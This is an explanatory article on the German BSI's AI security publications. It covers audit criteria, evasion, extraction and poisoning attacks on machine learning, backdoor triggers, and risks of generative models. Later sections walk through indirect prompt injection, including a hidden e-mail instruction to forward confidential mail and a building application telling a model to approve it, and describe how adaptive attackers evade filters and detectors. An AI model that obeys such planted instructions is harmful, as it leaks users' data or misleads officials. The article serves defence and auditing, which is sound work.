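# Germany's BSI on AI security: threat lists, audit criteria and the risks of generative models

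## The BSI and its publications on AI

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI) is Germany's national cybersecurity authority, headquartered in Bonn. Since 2021 it has published documents on the security of artificial intelligence (AI): lists of attacks, studies of what an outside examiner can check in an AI system, and catalogues of criteria for auditors, companies and public bodies. Most concern machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns its behaviour from example data. Few are binding. Their influence depends on whether providers, auditors and customers choose to use them, and on whether their requirements can be turned into tests with clear results.

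### Mandate and limits

Under section 1 of the BSI Act (lexmea, *BSIG 2025*), the BSI is a higher federal authority within the remit of the Interior Ministry and the central body for information security at national level. It must base its work on scientific and technical findings. In the conference talk *Towards Secure AI Systems* (2023), Arndt von Twickel, the head of one of its divisions, described its clientele as government, business and society.

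The BSI's Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence has been the central point of contact on AI for the federal government since 2019. It also coordinates work on test criteria, methods and tools, according to the BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* overview page. A branch office in Saarbrücken, open since 2021, has about 30 staff and two AI units, according to Markus Kühn's (2025) talk in Linz, *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*. One unit works on the security of AI, the other on assessment methods and consumer protection. When the Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI in May 2023, the BSI (2023) recommended regulation according to risk and application.

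The BSI has no mandate to pronounce on ethical or moral issues, according to *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, its web page for the AIC4 catalogue. AIC4 therefore deals with bias only where it affects information security. Von Twickel likewise assigned performance, robustness, IT security, safety and explainability to the BSI, but not ethics or user acceptance.

In practice the line is less clear. The BSI includes fairness and non-discrimination among the subjects of its Centre of Excellence, and *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, by the consultancy d-fine, lists fairness among the topics of a catalogue that the BSI published in 2025. The two positions may fit together because an auditor can measure how far error rates differ between groups of people without deciding which difference is fair.

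The BSI writes the AIC4 criteria and outlines how an auditor might apply them, but it does not check AI services against them itself. It does not select the auditors, take part in their work or receive their reports. The customer who relies on a report bears the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the provider's countermeasures.

The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), Germany's federal network regulator, coordinates supervision under the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems. Established authorities such as the financial supervisor BaFin remain responsible for their own sectors. The BSI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026) describes a planned arrangement in which the BSI would mainly provide technical expertise and have a formal role in biometrics.

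Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the BSI has enforcement powers in information security as well as an advisory role. They see a possible conflict because the BSI also supplies the security side of the first phase of the new institute, which is to have no regulatory tasks. AI developers may hesitate to share confidential information with an institute so close to an enforcer.

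The BSI usually addresses AI through voluntary documents. It calls the AIC4 criteria non-regulatory and their application voluntary, and the security consultancy usd describes the BSI's catalogue for generative AI in the federal administration as a non-binding guide. But in October 2026 the Stuttgarter Zeitung reported in *Künstliche Intelligenz* that Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, considers the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient. The two positions are partly compatible, because a provider who voluntarily submits to an outside audit takes on more than one who only signs a promise.

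### Learned behaviour and the examiner

A program that refuses a cash withdrawal when the amount exceeds the balance follows a rule that a programmer wrote. An examiner can find that rule in the code, read it, and test it with a few amounts above and below the balance.

To build a machine-learning system, developers choose a type of model and collect examples. A training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the examples. *KI und Informationssicherheit* (2025), published by the industry association Bitkom, distinguishes such systems from conventional software because they show the desired behaviour although nobody explicitly programmed each individual case. An examiner who wants to know why the model recognises a stop sign will find millions of parameters but no rule about stop signs.

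The examiner therefore also has to examine the training data. If someone mislabelled a batch of signs or added manipulated images, the fault will affect the model's behaviour but not appear in its program code. Von Twickel concludes that an examiner must consider the system's whole life cycle, from data collection to operation.

The number of possible inputs also makes neural networks hard to test. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 colour values. With 256 levels for each value, there are 256^3072 possible images, or roughly 10^7398, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Ordinary software can also have a huge number of possible inputs, but testers can see from its code which ones the program treats alike and pick a few from each group. They can't group a neural network's inputs this way, and the network may give different outputs for two images that look the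 same to a person.

It would help to read a model's inner workings, but this is not possible. Von Twickel contrasts the black-box properties of such models with classic IT and symbolic AI (systems whose rules people write down), which developers can design, test, tune and interpret directly. The BSI therefore holds that existing standards for conventional IT do not simply carry over to modern AI systems. For example, von Twickel reviewed the main automotive rules on safety and security and found that they largely lacked AI-specific features. He added in June 2023 that methods and tools for auditing AI were either missing or not yet practical enough. The BSI has published several catalogues since then, but on its AIC4 page it still treats how far an auditor can check robustness or explainability as an open question.

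### The vocabulary of an audit

A criterion is a written requirement against which an auditor can judge a system or an organisation. Many sensible questions do not meet this definition. For example, ALTAI, a self-assessment list from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, covers ecological, ethical, technical and legal matters, but the BSI notes that an auditor cannot formally check its questions. Evidence is the material an auditor uses to decide whether a criterion is met, such as test results, source code, records of where the training data came from, or minutes of a risk review.

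An audit is an examination in which someone compares evidence with criteria and records a judgement. *KI-Audit in der Arbeitswelt*, Waltl and Becker's framework for auditing and testing AI systems, covers external audits, internal audits and self-assessments under separate headings. All three can uncover faults, but only an external audit gives a customer the judgement of a party outside the provider's organisation.

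An external audit may result in an attestation or a certificate, which people often confuse. An attestation is an independent auditor's report on whether a provider meets stated criteria; no authority issues it. AIC4 uses attestation, as does C5, the BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. In certification, a body with recognised competence examines a product, process or organisation and issues a certificate of conformity. Certifiers also need rules, and the standards institute DIN (2026) has published a draft standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

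The BSI has a legal basis for issuing certificates in sections 52 to 55 of the BSI Act, which cover certification, declarations of conformity and labels (lexmea, *BSIG 2025*). However, there is no certification procedure for AIC4. A cloud provider that advertises an audit against "BSI criteria" has an auditor's report, but the BSI has not approved the service.

### From a threat to a report

Turning a known danger into a judgement that others can use takes four steps: somebody lists the threat, somebody writes a criterion to address it, an examiner gathers evidence, and the examiner issues a report.

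Von Twickel's trial audit tested a traffic-sign assistant against an attacker who slightly changes the camera image so that the software misreads the sign. The criterion was that performance must stay within the allowed worst-case error. The testers ran 2,580 manipulated images through the classifier, which got 552 right. Its accuracy was 21.40%, below the required 90%, so it failed.

The same classifier reached more than 99% accuracy on the standard collection of German traffic signs, so an examiner who checked only ordinary accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Heavy rain alone reduced its accuracy to 78.72% (2,031 of 2,580 signs), below the pass mark, so it failed again. If those images are a random sample of rainy scenes, the sampling error is under two percentage points, so chance does not explain the result. It is harder to establish whether the test images resemble the rain a car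 will meet on the road, and the sample size does not help with that.

The criterion refers to an "allowed worst-case error" but does not specify how much error is allowed or under which conditions, so the testers had to decide both before they could measure anything. They set the threshold at 90%. At 75%, the classifier would have passed the test in rain. Much of the judgement in an AI audit goes into turning a criterion into a test, and readers can assess the verdict only if the report gives the threshold and the reason for it.

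Two other checks in the trial used different kinds of evidence. One criterion required independent datasets for training, testing and evaluation. The testers read the source code, saw that it split the data into three separate sets, and recorded a pass without using a numerical threshold. Another criterion required an explanation of the model's decisions. The testers used an image with coloured regions marking the parts of the sign that most influenced the result. The classifier passed because these regions lay on the sign's figures, colours or shape.

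That second pass warrants less confidence now than in 2023. In a 2025 whitepaper on explainable AI, the BSI warned of problems with explanations that a separate method calculates after the model has produced its output, and questioned whether such methods are reliable enough for assessment procedures.

Criteria can also apply to an organisation. AIC4's criterion SR-02 requires a cloud provider to consider AI-specific attacks in its risk management. An auditor can check this from the provider's risk analysis. The finding will cover how the provider deals with such attacks, but it will not include a success rate like the 21.40% in the traffic-sign test. A customer needs to know which kind of criterion a favourable report is based on.

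### The publications from 2021 to 2026

Some of the main publications go further along this path than others. The date "by June 2023" means that von Twickel listed the title in his talk that month.

| Date | Title | Addressee | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) | Cloud providers, auditors, cloud customers | Criteria |
| 2021 | Towards Auditable AI Systems, with TÜV-Verband and Fraunhofer HHI | Specialists in testing and standards | Study |
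| May 2022 | Towards Auditable AI Systems: From Principles to Practice, with the same partners | Specialists in testing and standards | Study |
| By June 2023 | AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell | Developers | Threat list with defences |
| By June 2023 | Security of AI-Systems: Fundamentals (several volumes) | Specialists | Study |
| By June 2023; wider German edition March 2024 | Large Language Models, later Generative AI Models: Opportunities and Risks for Industry and Authorities | Companies and public authorities | Threat list with countermeasures |
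| August 2024 | Management Blitzlicht: Generative KI für Unternehmen | Organisations with little or no AI experience | Short guide |
| 2025 | Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context | Experts, including those on AI Act committees | Study |
| 2025 | QUAIDAL | Developers and providers who train AI systems | Criteria for training data |
| 2025 | Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance | Financial institutions | Test catalogue |
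| 2025 | Kriterienkatalog für generative KI in der Verwaltung | Federal administration | Criteria |
| Mid-2026 | AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), community draft | Providers, operators, those who develop or oversee AI | Audit framework |

The BSI began with AIC4, a full set of audit criteria, and only later issued its short guide to attacks for developers. A bibliographic record dates one German version of its paper on generative models, *Generative KI-Modelle* (2024), to March 2024, and the BSI has since extended the paper to cover image and video generators. The Allianz für Cyber-Sicherheit's *Management Blitzlicht* (2024) is a brief introduction to the safe use of AI for beginners.

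Kühn also lists guides that the BSI has published with foreign partners. British and American agencies led work on the 2023 guidelines for developing secure AI systems, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre led a 2024 guide for organisations that use AI. The BSI and the French agency ANSSI wrote recommendations for managers and developers on AI programming assistants. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 states are working on a "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of a system's components that lets buyers trace who supplied each one. An auditor could use such a list as evidence, though it is not an audit criterion.

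The age of the publications matters when reading the table. On its overview page, the BSI describes the AIC4 criteria as regularly revised, but on the catalogue's own page it explains that it has decided not to update the current version because international work on test criteria and methods is still moving quickly. C5, the catalogue that AIC4 extends, has meanwhile received a new version, C5:2026, according to *Bundesamt für Sicherheit i.d.Informationstechnik*, Elektronikpraxis' list of reports on the authority.

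The 2025 catalogues appeared in a different legal setting. The AI Act sets binding requirements on training data for high-risk systems, as heise online's *Data quality* notes in its report on QUAIDAL, so a provider may use a voluntary BSI document to prepare for a legal duty. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* recommends the two sectoral catalogues to organisations in other industries as well.

A5 has the widest scope. Its first criteria form a baseline module for any technology and application, and the draft includes an audit method modeled on C5's. The BSI accepted comments until 31 August 2026, according to usd's *A5* (2026).

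## Attacks on machine learning in the BSI's short guides

The BSI's short guide *AI security concerns in a nutshell* (April 2023) introduces developers to attacks on machine-learning systems. It covers evasion attacks, information extraction attacks, and poisoning attacks together with backdoors, though the BSI does not claim that it is comprehensive. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input to a finished model. In an information extraction attack, the attacker uses the model's answers to recover training data or copy the model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before the model is used.

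The BSI had worked on these attacks before. Three of its specialists, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), listed threats to integrity, the security goal of keeping data and results correct. Information extraction instead threatens confidentiality. The BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a long study written with Fraunhofer institutes and the testing company TÜViT, covers both goals and gives definitions, measures of success and the weaknesses of each defence.

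The guide's advice begins with ordinary IT security. *Hiding a tank in plain sight*, a blog summary of the guide, lists access controls, security updates, firewalls, log files and documentation of each development step. These measures can keep an intruder away from the training data, but they don't prevent attacks that alter the model's input, such as putting a sticker on a traffic sign.

The outcome of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. A grey-box attacker knows part of its architecture or training, and a white-box attacker knows all of it, including the defences. The BSI advises developers to test against at least a black-box and a white-box attacker, to find the upper and lower bounds of the model's resilience.

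### Evasion attacks

Write f(x) for the class that a model assigns to an input x. The attacker looks for a change d, of size at most e, such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x).

The number e limits the size of the change d that the attacker can make to x. In a targeted attack, f(x + d) must also equal a class the attacker chose in advance, such as "speed limit" for an image of a stop sign.

The size of d depends on the norm used to measure it. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single input value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so one large change can count as much as many small ones.

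A small invented model illustrates the attack. It multiplies three input values by the weights (2, −3, 1), adds the results, and answers "stop sign" if the score is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) the score is

2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The attacker may change each value by up to 0.1 and moves each one against the sign of its weight: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. The input becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the score is

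2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = −0.1.

The score has fallen by 0.6, which is 0.1 times the sum of the weights' sizes (2 + 3 + 1), and the decision has flipped. Any budget above 0.5 / 6, or about 0.083, would have flipped it.

Random disturbances of the same size are much less dangerous. There are eight ways to move three values up or down by 0.1, and only the one the attacker chooses changes the decision. A model can therefore cope well with noise and still fail under attack. The traffic-sign classifier in von Twickel's trial did much worse under attack than in heavy rain, although the attack and the rain do not change an image by the same amount.

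Larger inputs help the attacker. Suppose a similar model reads an image of 32 by 32 pixels, scales its 3,072 colour values to between 0 and 1, gives every value a weight of size 2, and again reaches a score of 0.5. Changing 64 of those values by one brightness level each would flip the decision without visibly changing the image.

A white-box attacker can calculate a neural network's gradient, which shows how a small change to each input value would affect the output. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the input in one step, in the direction that most increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack in von Twickel's trial, takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a set limit.

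An attacker who cannot see inside a model can train a substitute, create images that fool it, and try them on the real target. This works best when the two models have similar architectures and training data. Publicly available models and the common practice of building a new "student" model on an existing "teacher" make it easier. Cyber Daily's *German information security agency warns of the dangers of attacks on AI* notes that an attack on a widely used teacher may also work on its students. Evasion requires only control over an input and either knowledge of the model or a good enough substitute, so the article is wrong to say that all the attacks in the guide require some access to the training dataset.

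The guide's main defence is adversarial retraining, which the BSI considers the most feasible defence and recommends for every model that receives outside inputs. Developers attack their own model, add the manipulated images to the training data with the correct labels, and train again. The guide advises them to generate the attacks under several norms, because a model that withstands one kind of change may still be vulnerable to another. An attacker can also bend or shift an image slightly, changing many pixels in a way people hardly notice.

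*Hiding a tank in plain sight* also describes redundant systems with different architectures as a defence, since it is hard to find one manipulation that deceives both. But manipulated images often transfer between models, so a second model from a different supplier offers less protection than it might seem to. An auditor would have to run the same attack on both together. Other defences in the 2022 study are larger and more varied training sets, random transformations of training images, and detectors that flag suspicious inputs during operation. Random transformations have shown promise against black-box attackers but do not stop white-box ones.

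### Information extraction attacks

Many information extraction attacks need only permission to send inputs and read the answers. *Privacy and security in AI* (Demelius, Trügler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four of these attacks by what the attacker wants to learn.

| Attack | What the attacker wants to learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | The model's behaviour, architecture or parameters | A competitor sends thousands of inputs and trains a copy on the answers |
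| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | An insurer finds out that a person's file was in a clinic's cancer dataset |
| Model inversion | Features that characterise a class in the training data | Someone reconstructs a face from a face-recognition model |
| Attribute inference | A sensitive detail of an individual record | Someone combines public data with the model's answers to infer an address |

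Other publications define these attacks differently. SBA Research's *Trustworthy AI* (2025) defines model inversion as the reconstruction of attributes of training data, which is close to what Demelius and colleagues call attribute inference. If an audit report states only that a model withstood "model inversion", readers cannot tell which attack the auditor tried.

Membership inference exploits overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning general patterns. If a model is 99% confident about records from its training data but only 80% confident about similar new ones, an attacker can use the difference to identify the training records. To find such differences, attackers train "shadow models" that imitate the target. Attackers know which records they used to train the shadow models, so they can learn how the answers for those records differ from the answers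 for other records.

Developers can make this harder by preventing overfitting, removing sensitive details before training, and returning less information, such as only the most likely class without probabilities. The BSI adds that operators can inspect the sequence of queries. An attacker who wants data tends to send many similar queries, while one who wants to copy the model tends to send inputs unlike its original training data. An attacker can also use a stolen model to prepare an evasion attack, because they can study the copy without limits.

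Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee for individual records. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in at most one record, and let K be a randomised procedure, such as training with added noise. K is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[K(D) in S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) in S].

One person's record can then change the probability of any result only by a limited factor. The limit is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1, 2.72 for ε = 1 and more than 22,000 for ε = 10. A provider who advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε therefore reveals little about how strong the protection is.

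The BSI's 2022 study wrongly counts k-anonymity as an implementation of differential privacy. Under k-anonymity, each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others in certain listed attributes. This does not satisfy the definition of differential privacy, which is a stronger property, so an auditor should not accept k-anonymity as proof of it.

The BSI warns that developers find it very hard to choose the right amount of noise. Too much makes training impossible, and even a moderate amount can keep a model from learning groups with few examples. Other, unprotected data about the same people weakens the protection. The method also protects only the training data, so a provider who fears model theft needs another defence, such as encrypted neural networks, which the BSI describes as especially expensive to run.

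### Poisoning and backdoors

To poison a model, an attacker needs influence over its training data, its training procedure or the finished parameters. The simplest method is to change labels, so that the model learns false associations and performs worse. Developers expose a model to poisoning when they collect data from the web, download a pretrained model or pay another company to do the training. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send only their updates, a single malicious participant may be able to poison it.

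A backdoor is harder to notice than a general loss of quality. The BSI gives an example from automated driving. An attacker adds images of traffic signs bearing a yellow sticky note to the training data and gives them a wrong label. The model learns to connect the note with that label, so it misreads a real sign when the attacker sticks a yellow note on it. It reads signs without the note normally, which makes the manipulation difficult to detect during testing.

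A backdoored classifier can score 99% on 2,580 test images, just like a clean one, if none of them shows the trigger. Testing it on a million such images would not expose the backdoor either. The tester would have to guess the trigger or look for traces of it in the data and parameters.

The guide's first defence is therefore to use trusted sources for data and models. For models of doubtful origin, *Hiding a tank in plain sight* describes pruning, in which developers remove inactive neurons in the hope of removing the backdoor too. It also describes autoencoders, networks that can help find unusual patterns in data. The BSI's longer study also recommends further training on clean data. During operation, a detector can alter an incoming image in many ways and check whether the model's output changes. If it hardly ever does, the image probably contains a trigger, because the trigger alone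 determines the output.

These defences often rely on assumptions about the attacker, such as that the trigger has a certain size, shape or transparency. Some require access to the training data, which the buyer of a model may not have. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels correct and changes the images so slightly that a person inspecting them may see nothing wrong. The BSI considers it nearly impossible to ensure that training data from the web contains no harmful samples. Many AI applications depend on such data, which makes the advice to use trusted sources hard to follow.

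### Attackers who adapt, and the price of robustness

Many defences look strong because their inventors tested them against attacks that do not take the defence into account. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to overcome it. For example, a developer might randomly rotate each image before the model reads it, so that a finely tuned manipulation no longer works. The attacker can then search for a manipulation that works on average across many rotations, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. An attacker can also evade a detector by optimising the image to fool both the detector and the model.

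Researchers have broken a whole class of defences that work by hiding or distorting the gradient. The BSI concludes that an attacker with complete knowledge will eventually succeed, and that defences can only force the attacker to use more computing time or make a larger change. It also warns that many defences against poisoning have never been tested against an adaptive attack, which may create a false sense of security. A test result is therefore informative only if the tester tried to get around the defence and described how.

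Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy on normal inputs. If adversarial retraining allows large changes to an image, the manipulated image may look like a real member of another class, and a model that learns to keep the old label then makes more mistakes on genuine images. Pruning and differential privacy can lower performance too. The BSI advises developers to weigh accuracy and robustness according to the expected risk. The ordinary error rate will matter more for a photo album, but developers of a car's vision system may have to accept some loss of accuracy so that it can withstand a manipulated sign.

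Researchers had tested most of these methods on images, and the BSI says they may not carry over to text, sound or network traffic. It was also unclear how defences interact. Open questions in the 2022 study include whether poisoning makes a model more sensitive to evasion, and whether a detector for manipulated inputs would also find poisoned ones.

### Newer attacks and newer doubts

The BSI has since applied the term "evasion" to large language models (LLMs). *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) describes a further guide, for developers and IT managers, on malicious inputs that get around a model's safeguards. These inputs include prompt injection, which the BSI had already warned about in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023). According to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent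 threats*, the BSI warns that even leading AI providers struggle to defend against such attacks.

The formula for images does not fit instructions hidden in e-mails well. In the formula, e has a meaning because a manipulated photograph has to resemble the original. In an e-mail, the attacker can write anything, and there is no original from which to measure the distance. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026) lists some of the attacker's choices, such as the goal, the disguise, the point of entry and the component under attack. An auditor can count how many of a fixed set of attacks succeed, but cannot state the result as resistance to changes up to a certain size.

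The list of attacks has also grown. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, includes energy-latency attacks, which increase a system's power use or response time, as well as prompt theft and harmful fine-tuning of a finished model. It also lists Rowhammer, a way of flipping bits in a computer's memory. The BSI had already warned in 2022 that attackers could alter a deployed model's weights this way. Energy-latency attacks, however, have no obvious place in the short guide's three groups, because they only make a system slow or expensive.

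Poisoning looks more practical than it did in 2023. *LLM poisoning* (Ernst, 2025) cites work by the AI company Anthropic in which a small number of manipulated texts was enough to corrupt a language model reliably. If the number of texts matters more than their share of the data, a developer cannot dilute the poison by collecting more text. The German federal research agency Cyberagentur has made protecting the training process the next phase of its research programme on secure machine learning.

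According to Cyber Daily, the BSI's 2023 guide warns that models can learn misleading correlations from poor data, and recommends that developers understand a model's decisions before they use it. This advice has become weaker because the BSI has since come to doubt after-the-fact explanations of such decisions. If developers use these explanations to look for a backdoor, finding nothing suspicious does not prove that there is none.

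### What an auditor would still need

A developer can use the guide to decide which dangers to consider, but an auditor who has to write "passed" or "failed" needs a threshold. In its 2022 study, the BSI tells developers to improve their defences until the model reaches "the required level of resilience", but it doesn't set that level. A small change in the level can change the result. The invented three-value model passes with a budget of 0.08, because its score stays positive at 0.02, but fails with a budget of 0.09, because the score falls to −0.04.

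The auditor also needs a test procedure that specifies the attack, the norm, the number of steps and the attacker's knowledge. The study offers several measures for evasion: the share of attacks that succeed, the number of steps until the first success, and the smallest change that flips the decision. For poisoning, a tester can measure how much manipulated data it takes to cause a given drop in performance. If two providers each choose the measure that makes their own model look best, a customer cannot compare the results, so Demelius and colleagues call for standardised metrics. They also point out that testing a model against known attacks does not guarantee that it will withstand unknown ones. Formal verification can give such a guarantee within stated limits, but so far only for small networks.

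Someone also has to be responsible for each defence. Suppose a car manufacturer buys a sign classifier from a supplier who built it on a free model from the internet, and that model contains a backdoor. "Use trusted sources" is good advice for all of them, but it does not specify who must examine the model, who must keep the records, or who bears the residual risk if the examination finds nothing. In June 2023, two months after the guide appeared, von Twickel still listed determining accountabilities as an open task. AIC4, which includes criteria on robustness, is written for cloud providers, but a developer who works only from the short guide has to divide the duties by contract.

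## Risks of generative models and the BSI's countermeasures

Generative models produce new text, images or video from patterns in their training data. The BSI's main publication on their dangers is *Generative AI Models* by Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024), written for companies and public authorities that are considering using such models. The current edition, dated 17 January 2025, lists 28 risks (R1 to R28) and 20 countermeasures (M1 to M20). The short guide on machine-learning attacks covered only deliberate attacks on a model, while this paper also covers honest users who get bad results and criminals who use a working model as a tool.

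### Three editions

The BSI published the first edition, *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* ("Large AI Language Models"), in May 2023. It covered only LLMs, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

The April 2024 edition had the paper's new, broader title but still covered only LLMs. Alt and colleagues moved all the countermeasures into one chapter, because a single measure often helps against several risks. They also added a table matching measures to risks, and diagrams showing when in a model's life each risk arises.

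The 2025 edition added image and video generators. Twenty-one of its risks apply to text, images and video, six apply only to text, and one (R12, the use of models to gather knowledge for crimes) applies to text and images. The BSI's web page *Generative AI Models* (2025) mentions audio generators as a possible next addition.

The number of risks stayed at 28, but the BSI merged four of the old risks into two and added manipulated documents in a knowledge base (R18) and manipulated programs that prepare a model's inputs (R21). It also renumbered most of the others. Indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in outside text, was R25 in 2024 and is now R28. The old R28 was tampering with the evaluation models that developers use in fine-tuning. A company that wrote "R28" in its risk register in 2024 therefore has to check which risk the number refers to, and the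 BSI provides a conversion table.

### Proper use, misuse and attacks

The BSI groups the risks by origin. Nine arise in proper use, without any intent to harm. For example, many models run as online services, so the operator may see what users type and train on it (R2, lack of confidentiality). If the model manages someone's e-mail, this risk extends to the e-mails. A model can also process an unusual input incorrectly, or treat a sentence it was supposed to summarise as an instruction (R3, incorrect response). Because the outputs read well, people may trust them too much and stop checking them (R8, automation bias).

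Seven risks come from misuse, in which the model works as intended but someone uses its output to cause harm. A fraudster can use an LLM to imitate an executive's writing style and trick an employee into transferring money (R11, faking an identity). Programming assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and criminals can publish malware under one of those invented names, so that developers who follow the recommendation install it (R15, placement of malware).

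The remaining twelve risks are attacks on the model or its surroundings. They include new forms of the poisoning, information extraction and evasion attacks that the BSI had already described for image classifiers. In knowledge poisoning (R18), an attacker adds false documents to the collection the model consults, without changing the model itself. In training-data reconstruction (R22), an attacker gets an LLM to reproduce text from its training data, which can work even if the text appeared there only once or a few times. In R26, the user types manipulated instructions to get around the model's safeguards. In R28, a third party plants such instructions in a website, e-mail or document, and the user is usually the victim.

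The groups overlap in places. R16, for example, describes applications that run code written by an LLM. An attacker who gets the LLM to write harmful code can steal data or damage the system. The BSI counts this as misuse, but adds that it often involves prompt injection, which it counts as an attack. An organisation that skips the misuse group because it trusts its staff not to misuse the model would overlook this threat to its own servers.

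### From a risk to a countermeasure

The diagrams place risks and measures along a model's life cycle: planning, data collection and preparation, development, and operation. Letters show who can carry out each measure: D for developers (including those who only configure an existing model), O for operators and U for users.

The table lists seven measures against poisoned training data (R17), and three of them are for developers alone: managing the data (M4), protecting its integrity (M5) and ensuring its quality (M6). A company that rents a finished model cannot take these three measures. Before it signs a contract, it can ask the provider where the data came from (M1). It can also test the model (M11), although tests are unlikely to uncover a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

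The table marks which measures make each risk less likely or less damaging, but it doesn't show by how much. Careful selection of the model and operator (M1) is marked for 27 of the 28 risks, and comprehensive testing (M11) for 25. The table therefore gives an operator little help in deciding where to spend money first.

The wording of the measures shows how strongly the BSI recommends each one. "Should" means that the BSI strongly advises taking that step or a comparable one, while "can" marks an optional addition. An auditor could turn many of the "should" sentences into criteria, but could hardly fail an organisation for leaving out an optional step.

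Some measures create new risks. In retrieval-augmented generation (M14), a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages along with the user's question. This reduces invented answers and lets users see the source, but it makes knowledge poisoning possible. Ordinary security measures remain necessary, and for these the BSI refers organisations to C5, AIC4 and IT-Grundschutz, its general method for organising IT security.

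### An e-mail assistant reads a hostile message

Suppose an employee asks an LLM-based assistant to summarise the morning's e-mails, and one message from a stranger contains a hidden instruction to forward confidential correspondence to an outside address. The assistant's software combines the employee's request and the messages into one input. The model processes all of it in the same way and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from text it should only summarise. If the assistant has permission to send e-mail, it may forward the correspondence.

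This is R28. It is possible because a model can mistake text for an instruction. That weakness appears under R3 because it can occur even when nobody planted the text. The table lists twelve countermeasures against R28, and the last column below applies them to the assistant.

| Measure | For whom | Applied to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| M1 Selection of model and operator | Operator, user | Ask about safeguards, robustness and residual risks before buying |
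| M2 Explainability | Operator, developer | Show which message influenced the output |
| M8 Training on human feedback | Developer, user | Have trained staff rate answers, and adjust the model accordingly |
| M9 Robustness | Operator, developer | Train the model on manipulated inputs |
| M11 Comprehensive tests | All three | Send hostile test messages through the whole system |
| M12 Checks on inputs | Operator, developer | Remove hidden characters and mark outside text as data |
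| M13 Checks on outputs | Operator, developer | Filter links and active content from summaries |
| M15 Limited access to the model | Operator | Restrict the group of users and the computing time per request |
| M16 Awareness | All three | Teach employees that a message can manipulate its own summary |
| M17 Limited rights | Operator, user | Withhold permission to send, or require confirmation |
| M19 Logging and monitoring | Operator, user | Record which inputs led to which actions |
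| M20 Review of outputs | User | Compare important summaries with the original messages |

Ten of these measures also appear under direct manipulation (R26). The two additions, explainability and awareness, fit R28 because there the user needs protection from someone else. Explainability may help less than the table suggests, because the BSI has doubts about after-the-fact explanations.

Filters have an obvious limit when an attacker can try again. Suppose a filter stops 95% of hostile messages and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The probability that at least one of 20 messages gets past the filter is

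1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts will do better than this. The BSI suggests limiting the number of prompts per user (M15). This slows down a user who keeps rewording an attack, but not the stranger in this example, who isn't a user of the assistant and only has to send more e-mail.

Limiting the assistant's rights (M17) restricts what the model can do even if it follows hostile instructions. If the software gives the model no way to send messages, it cannot forward any. A standing instruction such as "never write to strangers" offers much weaker protection, because it is only text that the model must interpret, and a hostile message can contradict it. Alt and colleagues advise against using textual instructions to control who may see which documents in a retrieval system, because attackers can get around them.

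An assistant that cannot send anything may be of little use to the employee. The BSI's alternative is a confirmation button with an explanation of which part of the text triggered the action. The button is a "can" measure, so an operator can follow all the strong recommendations on rights without building one. It also works only if the employee reads the explanation before clicking, which automation bias makes less likely.

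Data can also leave without being e-mailed. A summary may contain a link to an external image, and the employee's program may pass information to an outside server when it loads the image. The operator therefore has to check outputs as well as remove permissions. The table's R28 row does not include careful handling of sensitive data (M18), although an assistant that never sees a confidential file cannot leak it. M18 is listed under the extraction of communication data (R25), so an operator who wants a full list for this assistant needs both rows. The BSI notes that the table is not exhaustive.

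Some risk remains even if the operator takes all these steps, because nothing, the BSI held in 2025, could completely and reliably prevent such manipulation. It considers the consequences potentially very critical when the model reads insecure sources, can access sensitive information, and has a channel through which that information can leave. Slides published by the Deutscher Landkreistag, the association of Germany's rural districts, call this combination the "lethal trifecta".

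The same slides contain a case that the three conditions do not explain well. A building application includes text telling the model to approve it at once, and the model does. The applicant steals no data and needs no channel to the outside. Removing one of the three conditions can prevent a leak, but a model that only reads public documents can still give a clerk a false recommendation. Similarly, the e-mail assistant could leave an urgent complaint out of its summary, and the employee would notice only by reading the original messages.

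### Zero trust and the guide on evasion attacks

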